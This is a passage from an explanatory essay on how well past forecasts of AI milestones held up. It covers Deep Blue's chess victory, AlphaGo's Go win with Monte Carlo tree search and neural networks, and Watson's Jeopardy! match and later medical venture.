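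Two other forecasts date from 1990. Compute!'s *Deep Thought* reported in February that Jim Adams of the ACM expected a computer champion within four years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil also predicted one in his book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*. He later gave his predicted date as the end of the decade, while The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* (1999) gave it as 1998. Kurzweil later explained that he had estimated how many moves ahead a program would have to look to play at champion level, and then projected the growth of computing power.

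### How Deep Blue worked

The 1997 version of Deep Blue ran on an IBM supercomputer made up of 30 linked workstations, each controlling 16 chips that Hsu had designed for chess. Each of the 480 chips could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Together they could in theory examine about a billion a second, but in practice the system sustained about 200 million.

A search of 12 plies went as follows:

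1. One workstation searched the first four plies in software, by which point there were about a thousand times as many positions as at the start.
2. All 30 workstations took these positions and searched another four plies, which multiplied the number by about a thousand again.
3. The chips searched the final four plies and scored the positions they reached.

Deep Blue searched further ahead where one side had few reasonable replies, up to about 40 plies in the most forcing lines. At the end of each line, the chips also followed any captures until the exchange was over. Without this step, a program might stop just after taking a knight and score the position as a knight ahead, even though the opponent could take a piece back on the next move. Hsu says Deep Blue searched close to 40 billion positions in total for each move it played.

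Deep Blue's evaluation function added up scores for features such as the value of the pieces, the safety of the king and the arrangement of the pawns. It had about 8,000 parts, many of them for special kinds of position. In Deep Thought, a program had set most of the weights by comparing the moves the machine rated highest with the moves masters had chosen in 900 games. Deep Blue's builders also drew on master games, but they adjusted the evaluation by hand with help from a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin. They changed individual weights between games during the 1997 match.

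Deep Blue had an opening book of about 4,000 positions, which several grandmasters had helped prepare. Once a game left the book, the machine could use a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games. It gave a bonus to moves that strong players had often chosen, but its search could still select a different move.

### The matches of 1996 and 1997

The chips took far longer to design than the 1990 schedule allowed. According to Hsu's *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, design work was not fully under way until 1992, and the first version was ready in 1995. Deep Blue first played Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the opening game, the first time a reigning champion had lost to a computer at normal tournament pace. The score was level after four games, but Kasparov won the last two to take the match 4–2.

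Hsu took this as evidence that speed was not enough. Kasparov had identified the machine's weaknesses during the match and targeted them, as he had said the best players would. Levy had similarly beaten the program Cray Blitz 4–0 in 1984, although the two were of comparable strength. A program's rating comes mostly from single games against many opponents, but in a match one opponent has several games to learn its weaknesses.

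Hsu's team gave chess knowledge priority over speed when they revised the chips. Hsu estimates that more work on the software could have made the system two to four times as fast, but the team spent the time on the evaluation instead. Even so, the new machine was about twice as fast as the old one.

In the rematch in New York in May 1997, Kasparov won the first game and Deep Blue won the second. After three draws, Deep Blue won the sixth game and the match, 3½–2½.

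The machine's score of two points out of six in 1996 implies a rating roughly 120 points below Kasparov's, and its three and a half out of six in the rematch implies one about 60 points above his. At Thompson's rate, doubling the speed would account for at most 80 points of that 180-point difference. The rest could reflect better chess knowledge or chance, since one game going the other way would shift either rating estimate by more than 100 points. Kasparov resigned the second game of the rematch in a position that later analysis suggests he could have drawn. A draw would have made the final score 3–3, and the landmark might have come later.

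The result was also much closer than the 1990 forecast implied. A machine rated 500 points above Kasparov should score about 5.7 out of six. Part of the shortfall comes from speed, because Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second rather than a billion. If each extra ply takes six times the work and adds 200 points, running five times slower loses about 180 points. That leaves an expected lead of 320 points and a score of about 5.2, whereas Deep Blue scored 3.5. Six games is a small sample, but the remaining gap is consistent with plies beyond the ninth being worth less than 200 points each.

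### Hardware and software

Faster computers account for only part of the progress. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, estimated in 2013 that chess programs had gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades. She attributed roughly half of the gain to hardware, but warned that the estimates were very noisy. That makes hardware's share about 25 points a year, roughly half of what the calculation from Thompson's results gives. A lower figure is to be expected if searching deeper brings diminishing returns.

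Some software improvements strengthened programs as much as many years of faster hardware would have. In an early measurement, a program that followed captures to the end was as strong as one that searched four plies deeper without doing so. Searching four plies deeper takes up to a thousand times as much computation, while following captures usually takes only two to four times as much. If computer speed doubles every 18 months, a thousandfold increase takes about 15 years.

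Deep Fritz also indicates how much software contributed. When it beat Kramnik 4–2 in 2006, it ran at a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's speed. Yet it searched an average of 17 or 18 plies in the middlegame, compared with Deep Blue's 12, because it was better at skipping moves not worth examining. Someone who forecast chess strength from hardware alone would have missed this gain. But software had been raising the programs' ratings for decades, so a forecaster who extended the trend in ratings would have included it without knowing which ideas were coming.

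### How far off the forecasts were

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Computer champion by 1967 | 1997, thirty years late |
| 1968 | McCarthy and Michie | A program beats Levy by 1978 | 1989, eleven years late |
| 1973 | Levy | A computer champion is science fiction | Wrong after 24 years |
| 1984 | Levy | A grandmaster loses a tournament game by 1994 | Right, in 1988 |
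| 1988 | Kasparov | No grandmaster loses before 2000 | Wrong within the year |
| 1990 | Adams | Computer champion by 1994 | Three years late |
| 1990 | Hsu and colleagues | Computer champion perhaps as soon as 1992 | Five years late |
| 1990 | Kurzweil | Computer champion by 1998 or 2000 | Right |

The early forecasts of a computer champion, made without a measured trend, missed by decades, while those of 1990 missed by a few years at most. But the later forecasters were much closer to the event, which left them less room for error. Simon and Newell expected a win within ten years, and it took about forty. Hsu and colleagues named a date two years away, and it took nearly seven. Both waits were more than three times as long as predicted, so in proportion the people building the machine did little better than the optimists of 1957, even though they had a trend to work from.

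Their main mistakes were about their own project. They underestimated how long the chips would take, and they assumed that searching one ply deeper would help a very strong program as much as a weak one. Kurzweil's forecast did not depend on any one team's schedule, which may be why it held up better. A single correct date could still be luck, particularly as IBM's decision to pay for the machine affected when it was ready.

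In 1963 Shannon wrote that people prophesy from past trends, and so predict faster trains but overlook the possibility of aeroplanes (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016). In chess, however, a trend measured on programs of the 1970s and early 1980s still applied, at least roughly, to Deep Blue, because the machine that beat Kasparov used a greatly improved version of the method Shannon had outlined in 1949.

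## Was the Go victory of 2016 foreseeable?

After Deep Blue's victory, sceptics pointed to Go as the game in which humans would keep beating machines. The astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut told *The New York Times* in 1997 that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer" (quoted in Smithsonian Magazine). His evidence was that a reasonably intelligent person could learn the game and beat every existing program within a few months.

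Hut was right that Go programs were weak. Go players offset a difference in strength with handicap stones, which the weaker player puts on the board before the game. In 1998 strong players could give programs 25 to 30 stones and still win. But how weak programs are in one year does not show how fast they are improving, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol only 19 years after Hut's remark.

### Why the chess method failed on Go

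A chess machine like Deep Blue searches many moves ahead and quickly scores the positions it reaches. Go has too many possible moves for such a deep search, and no quick way to score positions. According to Communications of the ACM, the first two moves can be played in more than 100,000 ways in Go, compared with 400 in chess. Future of Life Institute's *Are humans dethroned in Go* (2016) puts the number of possible move sequences at about 35^80 (roughly 10^124) for chess and 250^150 (roughly 10^360) for Go.

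The number of moves available at each turn matters more than these totals, because no program searches either game to the end. Even with perfect alpha-beta pruning, each extra ply multiplies the work by about 16 in Go and 6 in chess. The work that lets a chess program search 12 plies ahead would therefore let a Go program search only about eight.

Scoring a position was the harder problem. A stone is worth counting only if the opponent cannot capture it, so Go programs could not just count the pieces. They needed a separate search to find out which stones were safe. Feng-hsiung Hsu of the Deep Blue team estimated in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that determining whether one group of stones could be captured might require searching between 1,000 and 1,000,000 positions. A typical game can have more than ten such groups on the board, and whether one can be captured may depend on what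 happens to another.

Go programmers therefore coded expert knowledge by hand, and their programs gained almost nothing from faster computers. Unlike in chess, forecasts of computer speed did not help predict how well Go programs would play.

### Two forecasts that assumed brute force

In an article in the Taipei Times (2006), Bob Myers, who ran a website called Intelligent Go, assumed that scoring a Go position takes at least 100 times as long as scoring a chess position, and that Go has four times as many moves at each turn. He concluded that the chess method would need 10^27 times as much computing power for Go as for chess. (The newspaper printed 1,027, but computers would have closed a gap that small in about 15 years.) A factor of 10^27 is about 90 doublings, which would take 135 years at 18 months each, so Myers predicted a computer that powerful in the 22nd century.

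Myers's answer depends heavily on how far ahead the program has to look. A factor that starts at 100 and quadruples with each ply reaches 10^27 after about 42 plies of search. Deep Blue typically searched 12. At that depth, his other assumptions give a factor of about 1.7 billion and a date in the early 2050s.

A year later Hsu started from the same method and predicted a champion-level machine within ten years. He planned to skip far more of the search:

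1. The program would imagine giving the opponent two moves in a row. If it still stood well after that, it would abandon the line as already won. Together with alpha-beta pruning, this trick cuts the growth per ply to about the fourth root of the number of moves, or less than 4 for Go. A 12-ply search would then be no larger than Deep Blue's.
2. The program would store its conclusions about each group of stones and reuse them until something nearby changed. Hsu hoped this would hold the cost of scoring a position to a million positions at most.
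3. New chips would pay for that. He expected one chip to run 100 times as fast as Deep Blue, several hundred chips together to add another factor of 100, and ten years of progress a third. The product is a million.

AlphaGo beat Lee within the ten years Hsu had forecast, but not by the method he expected. Google's account, *AlphaGo* (2016), states that Deep Blue searched thousands of times more positions than AlphaGo. Hsu had expected the winning machine to search a million times faster than Deep Blue, so he overestimated the necessary search by a factor of billions. His correct date is weak evidence for his reasoning, since nobody built the machine he described.

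Hsu acknowledged that all the leading Go programmers belittled brute force, but compared them to the chess experts who had been wrong about it forty years earlier. A reply on the blog Numenware, *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, offered a better guess about method than Hsu's, arguing that Monte Carlo search was obviously the most promising direction.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Rémi Coulom's method of 2006 avoids the problem of scoring an unfinished position. The program builds up a tree of possible moves by repeating four steps thousands of times:

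1. Starting from the current position, it follows moves it has already tried, picking at each turn the one that seems most worth another look.
2. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds it.
3. From there it plays the game to the end with more or less random moves. A finished game is easy to score.
4. It records the win or loss for every move along the path.

At the end it plays the move it has tried most often. A common rule for the first step, known as UCT, gives each move the value

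w/n + c × √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of times the program has tried the move, w is the number of wins that followed, N is the number of tries for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves the program has seldom tried. Suppose that after 100 tries, move A has won 48 out of 80 and move B 10 out of 20. With c set to 1, A's value is 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84 and B's is 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98. The program looks at B next, although A has the better record.

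Random games are a poor guide to any one position. But as the program concentrates on the better moves, more of its random games begin from positions that sensible play would produce, and the averages become more reliable. Faster computers also help because they can play more of these games in the same time.

Programs soon climbed the Go rankings, which run from 30 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan to 7 dan for strong amateurs. (Professionals have a dan scale of their own, up to 9.) David Fotland added Monte Carlo search to his older program, The Many Faces of Go, which became a strong 1 dan, according to a document in the archive of the American Go Association. By 2011 a program called Zen had reached 5 dan on KGS, a server where people and programs play each other online. Handicap games against professionals show the same progress:

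| Year | Program | Professional it beat | Handicap stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | MogoTW | Catalin Taranu | 7 |
| 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki | 5, then 4 |
| 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida | 4 |
| 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui | 0 |
| 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol | 0 |

In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in program strength and predicted that Go programs would pass the best humans in four years. Brundage (2016) reviewed such forecasts in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published just before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, and counts this one as one year off.

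Then progress slowed. In 2014 Coulom's own program, Crazy Stone, lost a match without handicap to a German 6-dan amateur. *Wired* asked that year how long it would be before a program could beat a top player. Slate's *A computer, Google's AlphaGo, has beaten a human Go champion. What's next?* (2016) recalls that Crazy Stone had "no chance" yet and that Coulom guessed ten years. *Wired* warned that even this might be too optimistic. Coulom, who had invented the search method that AlphaGo would use, overestimated the wait by about eight years.

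### Networks that predict expert moves

A strong Go player sees at once that only a few moves in a position deserve attention. In 2014 researchers began to get something similar from neural networks by training them on records of expert games to predict the next move. That December, a group that included David Silver and Aja Huang of DeepMind published a network that predicted 55 per cent of expert moves. When it played its first choice, without any search, it beat GNU Go, a traditional program, in 97 per cent of games.

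Facebook built a similar network, Darkforest, which ranked at 1 to 2 dan without search. MIT Technology Review's *How Facebook's AI researchers built a game-changing Go engine* reported that a later version with search beat the plain network about 90 per cent of the time, and suggested that humans might soon lose their lead. Brundage reports that the program gained two or three dan in a few months and reached 5 dan, with only one or two people working on it.

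These results were public, and some people drew the right conclusion. At a conference in early 2015, Brundage asked Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a form of two-player poker, when a superhuman Go program would exist. Bowling said it would take five years at most.

Even people who expected a machine to win could be wrong about how. According to a 2012 book on reinforcement learning, which den Hengst quotes in a blog post, such methods were of little use in Go because a program could hardly learn an accurate value function (an estimate of how the game will turn out from any position). AlphaGo learned such a function three years later.

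### How AlphaGo worked

DeepMind built AlphaGo in stages:

1. The policy network learned to predict human moves from about 30 million positions in 160,000 games by strong players on KGS. It reached 57 per cent accuracy, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.
2. A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself, and reinforcement learning adjusted it towards moves that won rather than moves a person would play.
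3. The games from self-play supplied positions with known results. From these a second network, the value network, learned to estimate the chance of winning from any position.
4. During a match, Monte Carlo tree search combined the two networks. The policy network told the search which moves to try first. At each new position, the program averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game played to the end.

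In the search, AlphaGo favoured the move with the highest value of

average result + c × P / (1 + n)

where P is the probability that the policy network gives the move and n is how often the search has tried it. An unlikely move gets a small bonus and may wait a long time for its first try. But the bonus of every move shrinks as n grows, so after many tries the results count for more than the network's first impression. That is how AlphaGo came to play move 37.

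According to Google, the policy network makes the search narrower and the value network makes it shallower. The two networks thus dealt with both problems that had made the chess method fail at Go. AlphaGo still contained some features its makers had written by hand, and both Silver and Huang knew a great deal about computer Go before they designed it.

### What people expected before the match

In October 2015 AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, in London. It won all five formal games, though Fan won two of five informal games played at a faster pace. DeepMind withheld the result until 27 January 2016, when it also announced a match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional.

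Lee Sedol predicted that he would win in a landslide. Jonathan Schaeffer, who had built the checkers champion Chinook, compared AlphaGo to an inexperienced child prodigy and also expected Lee to win. Hajin Lee, a professional and the secretary-general of the International Go Federation, thought the chances were equal. They were judging by AlphaGo's games against Fan, in which experts had found mistakes, and they did not know how much AlphaGo had improved in the five months since.

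DeepMind did know, because its staff could play the current version against the October version as often as they liked, and they had hired Fan to help. Brundage noted that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, seemed confident and had access to such results. Brundage also made his own rough projection from outside the company. He took DeepMind's published figures for how AlphaGo's rating rose with more hardware and extended them to about five minutes of thinking per move. This put the program at about 3500 points, roughly Lee's level, without counting any improvement in the software. He gave AlphaGo "a very good chance" of winning.

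AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth. A score of 4–1 implies a lead of about 240 rating points, but one more win for Lee would have reduced the estimate to about 70. The match therefore did not show precisely how much stronger AlphaGo was.

AI Impacts dates superhuman Go to 2017. In May of that year AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, and in October DeepMind presented a version that beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. Grace (2020) reasons in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that if the May version could win more than 11 per cent of its games against Ke, the October version would win more than half.

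### Learning without human games

The October version, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and was given only the rules. Its makers removed the human game records, the hand-written features and the quick games played to the end, and replaced the two networks with one that gave both move probabilities and an estimate of the winner.

AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search. In each position the search examined many lines and usually ended up with a better choice of move than the network had first suggested. Training then adjusted the network to reduce the error

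(z − v)² − Σ π × ln p

z is the final result of the game (1 or −1), and v is the network's estimate of it. For each move, π is the share of the search spent on that move, and p is the probability the network had given it. The first part trains the network to predict the winner, and the second trains it to suggest immediately the moves that the search took longer to find. Better suggestions let the next search go deeper, and the cycle repeats over millions of games.

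In March 2016, Brundage wrote that it was too soon to say whether a Go program could learn to play well without human games, although Hassabis had announced that DeepMind would try. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without them, later won 89–11 against the version that beat Ke. That result puts it about 360 Elo points higher, so the human games had not been necessary.

AlphaZero followed in December 2017, without the features of AlphaGo Zero that were specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero had used the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change what a Go position means, which is not true in chess. AlphaZero beat AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40 and the shogi program Elmo by 90 to 8, with two draws. In chess it won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

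AlphaZero scored 64 points out of 100 against Stockfish at chess, which implies a lead of about 100 rating points. Of the three results, only the one in Go showed a smaller gap in playing strength. Critics objected that DeepMind had run Stockfish under unfavourable settings. In a longer match of 1,000 games, published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, a lead of about 50 points. DeepMind had shown that a program could learn chess from the rules alone, but chess engines had been superhuman for a decade and the new one was only somewhat stronger.

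### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

Here are the forecasts for Go side by side, measured against the Lee match of March 2016:

| Year | Forecaster | Date expected | Basis | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Hut | 2097 or later | Weakness of current programs | Over 80 years |
| 2006 | Myers | 22nd century | Brute force | Over 80 years |
| 2007 | Hsu | By 2017 | Brute force | Right date, wrong method |
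| 2011 | Yamashita | 2015 | Trend in strength | One year |
| 2014 | Coulom | About 2024 | Judgement | Eight years |
| 2015 | Bowling | By 2020 | Judgement | Right |

AlphaGo surprised many experts, but Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of their expectations. He suspected that the common claim that it arrived a decade early rested on a few selected opinions. CNRS News reported before the Lee match that the field had not expected such progress for another ten years or so, and Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, still describes AlphaGo's win as coming a decade before many experts thought possible.

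A better test is to compare AlphaGo with the earlier record. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) offers a method. It calls progress discontinuous when it runs far ahead of the past trend, and measures the jump in years:

jump = (actual level − expected level) / past progress per year

AI Impacts counts a jump of at least ten years' progress as substantial. It found one or more such jumps in 20 of the 38 technological trends it examined, though it had picked trends that seemed likely to contain them. *Historic trends in chess AI* reports none in chess ratings from 1984 to 2018, where the most notable jump was four years' progress in 2008. Go is not among AI Impacts' 21 case studies.

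The handicap games allow a rough version of the calculation. The handicap fell from seven stones to four between 2010 and 2013, or one stone a year. At that rate, a program would have needed one or two stones against a top professional in early 2016. AlphaGo needed none, so it was at least a year or two ahead of the trend. It may have been further ahead, because a handicap doesn't measure how far a program is above its opponent. A jump of a year or two would be ordinary by the standards of chess. But someone who looked only at 2012 and 2013, when the handicap stayed at four stones, would have measured no progress, and any later improvement would have looked enormous by comparison. There were too few games, against different opponents, to tell which trend was right.

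Part of the jump came from hardware. The largest version of AlphaGo that DeepMind described used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, which run neural networks well. Brundage found no earlier Go program using more than about 36 ordinary processors. The smallest version of AlphaGo, with 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. More hardware raised the program from about 2200 points, an amateur level, to well over 3000, a professional level. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was probably better than its rivals on equal hardware, but by much less than the headlines implied.

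Spending on training grew as well. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* estimates that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* found that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows only about tenfold in five years. Most of the remaining growth came from developers paying to use more chips at once, so a forecast based only on the speed of computers would have missed it.

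The trend in chess held because the method stayed the same. In Go the method changed in 2006 and again around 2015, and the second change coincided with a large increase in effort, with 15 to 20 people at DeepMind on the project. Yamashita's forecast came close partly because two errors cancelled out. Monte Carlo programs improved more slowly after 2011 than he had assumed, but neural networks and Google's resources then made up the lost time.

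Coulom's ten-year estimate may have been sensible for small teams improving Monte Carlo programs on ordinary computers. Brundage reports that game AI experts at a gathering around the beginning of 2015 generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress in Go. Anyone predicting the date of a computer victory therefore had to guess whether such a company would take an interest, and Google had bought DeepMind in 2014.

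## What did the Jeopardy! victory show, and what followed it?

After Deep Blue, IBM wanted another contest that would attract as much attention but was closer to its business. In 2006 one of its computer scientists, David Ferrucci, proposed building a machine to win at *Jeopardy!*, according to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*. The machine, Watson, won in 2011. Its builders had measured their progress closely enough to predict how often it would win practice games. IBM's next prediction, that the same technology would help doctors treat cancer, was much less accurate.

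### What the quiz demands

*Jeopardy!* clues are in ordinary English, whereas a chess program receives a position in exact notation. Three players choose clues from a board of six categories with five clues each. Once the host has read a clue aloud, a light comes on and the players may press their buzzers. Anyone who presses early has to wait half a second before trying again. The first to press after the light comes on answers. A correct answer adds the clue's dollar value to the player's score, while a wrong one subtracts it and gives the others a chance to answer.

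Three clues in each game are Daily Doubles. Only the player who picks a Daily Double may answer it, and that player bets money on the result before answering. The game ends with Final Jeopardy, in which all three players bet on one clue after seeing only its category.

Jeopardy! clues can be about almost anything. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) examined 20,000 of them and found 2,500 different kinds of answer, such as a country, a film or a chess manoeuvre. The 200 most common kinds covered less than half of the clues, so the team could not simply write rules for each kind. Looking up the answer in a database worked for fewer than 2 per cent of clues. Some clues involve wordplay. In the category Rhyme Time, "It's where Pele stores his ball" calls for "soccer locker". IBM and the show's producers agreed to leave out clues with pictures or sound, and clues that the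 host had to explain.

### How Watson answered a clue

Watson's software, DeepQA, combined more than a hundred techniques, none of them reliable alone. It worked from a stored collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works, and had no access to the internet during a game. One of the team's examples is the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974":

1. **Question analysis.** Watson analysed the grammar of the clue and looked for words that showed what kind of answer it needed. It also split complicated clues into parts that it could answer separately.
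2. **Candidate answers.** Several search programs looked for relevant text and extracted several hundred possible answers, including "Nixon". A quick check then cut these to about a hundred.
3. **Evidence scoring.** Watson searched again for each remaining candidate, this time adding its name to the words of the clue. More than 50 scoring programs assessed what it found. One passage read "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". A program that counted matching words scored Ford and Nixon almost equally, but one that compared grammatical roles preferred Nixon, who had received the pardon.
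4. **Confidence.** Watson merged different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe". It then combined the scores into an estimate of how likely each answer was to be right. It had learned how to weight the scores from past clues with known answers.
5. **The decision to buzz.** Watson pressed the buzzer if its confidence in the best answer was above a threshold.

If a clue is worth D dollars and Watson's confidence is c, an attempt gains on average

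c × D − (1 − c) × D = (2c − 1) × D

which is positive when c is above one half. Late in a game the scores matter too. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, point out that a player with just under half the leader's score may have to try the last clue at any confidence, because staying silent guarantees a loss.

For a Daily Double, Watson chose the bet b that gave it the best chance of winning the game:

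chance of winning = p × V(S + b) + (1 − p) × V(S − b)

Here p is the probability of answering correctly, S is Watson's score, and V is its chance of winning from the score that results. A neural network had learned to estimate V by reinforcement learning, over millions of simulated games. In one practice game, Watson had $11,000 and its opponents had $4,200 each. Watson put p at 75 per cent because it had answered all four earlier clues in the category correctly. Under the formula, the best bet was about $9,300. The team had added a penalty for risk, which reduced the bet to $6,700 but lowered the chance of winning only from 76.6 to 76.4 per cent. If p had been 45 per cent, the best bet would have been the minimum of $5.

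### How the team measured its progress

Ferrucci's team judged each version of the system by the share of clues it attempted and by its precision, the percentage of those answers that were right. A system that could answer 40 per cent of clues correctly, and identify exactly which ones, would have 80 per cent precision if it attempted half of all clues. If it could not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, its precision would stay at 40 per cent however few clues it attempted. Plotting precision against the share attempted therefore showed both how many clues a system could answer correctly and how well it could identify them.

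The team put human players on the same graph, using the winners of nearly 2,000 past games. It called the resulting patch of dots the "Winners Cloud". When the project began, IBM already had a question-answering program called PIQUANT, among the best of its time. After four weeks of adaptation, PIQUANT got only 13 per cent of *Jeopardy!* clues right. The last column below gives the number of right answers minus wrong ones per hundred clues, treating all clues as equally valuable:

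| Player or system | Share answered | Precision | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT, start of project | 100% | 13% | −74 |
| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% | 70% | 28 |
| Watson, 2010 | 70% | 85% | 49 |
| Typical winner of a game | 40–50% | 85–95% | about 36 |
| Ken Jennings, 74 wins in a row | 62% | 92% | 52 |

In 2008 Watson needed two hours to answer one clue on a single processor, but the work could be split up because separate processors could check different candidate answers at the same time. Two hours of work divided among 2,500 cores takes about three seconds, and the 2010 version answered most clues within five seconds.

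The table overstates Watson's strength relative to human winners, because they could answer only the clues on which they buzzed first, while Watson's tests had no buzzer. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that the ten best players in the show's records tried to answer about 86 per cent of clues, with a precision of about 92 per cent, which would put them at 71 in the last column. In 2010 Watson could compete with ordinary winners but could still answer fewer clues correctly than the best players. Ferrucci and colleagues said that Watson had to improve before it could face those players, and that progress had slowed in recent months because the remaining problems were either very hard or affected few clues.

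IBM also tested Watson in practice games against former contestants, in a copy of the television studio. Watson won 47 of 73 games against ordinary contestants between October 2009 and March 2010. In autumn 2010 an improved version won 39 of 55 against much stronger players, who had reached at least the semi-finals of the show's Tournament of Champions.

Before the second series, the team predicted the results with a simulator that contained no actual clues. For each simulated clue, it drew at random whether each player would buzz and whether the answer would be right, at rates based on Watson's tests and about 3,000 past episodes. It predicted that Watson would win 72.4 per cent of the games, and Watson won 70.9 per cent. It was less accurate about how often Watson would be ahead before Final Jeopardy, predicting 81 per cent when the actual figure was 89. Adjusting the simulator afterwards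 to fit the real games hardly improved its predictions.

This was a forecast of how well the system would play, like those AlphaGo's developers could make from their own test games. It looked only a few months ahead, and the system already existed. Still, it was good evidence about the televised match. A machine that beats strong champions in about seven games out of ten is likely to do well against the two best players, though it could plausibly lose.

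### The match

IBM recorded the match on 14 January 2011 at its research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, almost four years after the work began, as Ferrucci (2013) recalled. The show broadcast it over three evenings in February. Watson's opponents were Jennings, who had won 74 games in a row, and Brad Rutter, who had won more prize money than anyone else on the show.

| Player | First game | Second game | Total |
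|---|---|---|---|
| Watson | $35,734 | $41,413 | $77,147 |
| Ken Jennings | $4,800 | $19,200 | $24,000 |
| Brad Rutter | $10,400 | $11,200 | $21,600 |

The second game was closer than the totals suggest. According to HPCwire's *Watson Goes Undefeated in Three Night Jeopardy Series* (2011), Jennings at one point led Watson by $15,000 to $6,273.

Watson's best-known mistake came in Final Jeopardy of the first game. The category was US cities, and the clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. Jennings and Rutter both correctly answered Chicago, but Watson wrote "What is Toronto?????" Its programmers had added the question marks to show low confidence.

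Rashid (2011) reports in *IBM’s Watson Wins in ‘Jeopardy,’ Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography* that Ferrucci explained the mistake by saying Watson had learned not to rely on category names, which are often little help in finding the answer. The clue itself did not ask for a US city. Some American towns are also called Toronto, and the Canadian city has a baseball team in the American League. Chicago was Watson's second choice.

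Watson's answer was wrong, but its confidence in that answer was low. Rashid gives the figure as about 30 per cent, while a writer quoted by Mind Matters (2019), who wrote a book on the contest, puts it at 14. With confidence that low, Watson would normally not have buzzed, but every player has to answer in Final Jeopardy. It had bet only $947, so it lost little. The same writer reports that IBM had a "dumb team" whose job was to prevent embarrassing answers. The developers had foreseen this kind of failure but could not predict which clue would cause it.

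### Did Watson win on speed?

Watson could not see or hear. It received each clue as a text file when the words appeared on the stage screen, and an electronic signal marked when the buzzers opened, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI Crushes Humans in Second Round of Jeopardy*. A mechanical finger then pressed the button. An IBM spokeswoman told the Associated Press (2011) that the show had insisted on a real button for fairness, and IBM considered the arrangement fair.

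People react more slowly than Watson. In The New Yorker (2011), the surgeon Scott Wolfe estimated that a person takes about 300 milliseconds to recognise a signal and another 100 to press a button. "A computer is basically going to beat a human every time," he said. A contestant can buzz faster by guessing when the light will come on, but risks pressing too early. In the second game, Jennings and Rutter sometimes beat Watson to the buzzer even though it had the right answer.

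IBM's own figures show that Watson had a large advantage on the buzzer. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that when Watson and two of the very best players all tried to buzz, Watson would be first 70 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three were equally fast. Jennings later wrote that "without its buzzer edge, Watson isn't yet good enough to beat top human players", according to Computerwoche's *IBM's Watson Edges Harvard Students in Jeopardy Quiz*. Estimates of how many clues the best players can answer support his view.

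Betting mattered as well. In simulations, Watson won 50 per cent of its games with simple rules for choosing clues, betting and buzzing, and 70 per cent with its full set of strategies. Human contestants bet too cautiously. On the last Daily Double of a game they bet $2,870 on average, whereas the best bets would have averaged $6,220.

Speed and betting are part of *Jeopardy!*, and nobody discounts a human champion's wins because of quick reflexes, so Watson won fairly at the game as IBM and the producers set it up. But its margin of more than three to one over Jennings does not measure how much better it was at answering questions, and it may not have been better at all. A buyer who wanted a machine to answer questions, with no one to race against, would have learned more from the precision figures.

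### From the quiz to the clinic

IBM was already advertising other uses for Watson during the broadcast. David Shepler, an IBM manager, called the possible applications "limitless", and the company hoped to sell the technology to hospitals and call centres, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Watson wins ‘Jeopardy!’ finale; Ken Jennings welcomes ‘our new computer overlords’* (2011).

Some evidence suggested that DeepQA could do other work. In 2008 the team tried it on questions from TREC, an established test for question-answering programs, and it got about 35 per cent right. After the team spent a few weeks adding parts of older programs built for TREC and training the system on TREC questions, its accuracy rose above 60 per cent. PIQUANT, which IBM had developed largely for TREC, had scored less than 50 per cent. However, TREC resembled a quiz in most respects, because its questions are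 also short and factual and have known answers.

Moving from quizzes to cancer treatment was a much bigger change. In 2012 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began work with IBM on software to advise doctors on leukaemia. A 2016 audit by the University of Texas System, which includes the hospital, found that the project had cost more than $62 million. The software had not gone into regular use, and nobody had adapted it to the hospital's new electronic records. The auditors criticised how the hospital had handled contracts and payments but expressly gave no opinion on how well the technology worked, so the cost is better evidence of poor management than of bad medical advice. IBM maintained that the research had succeeded and that the hospital could probably have put the software into use.

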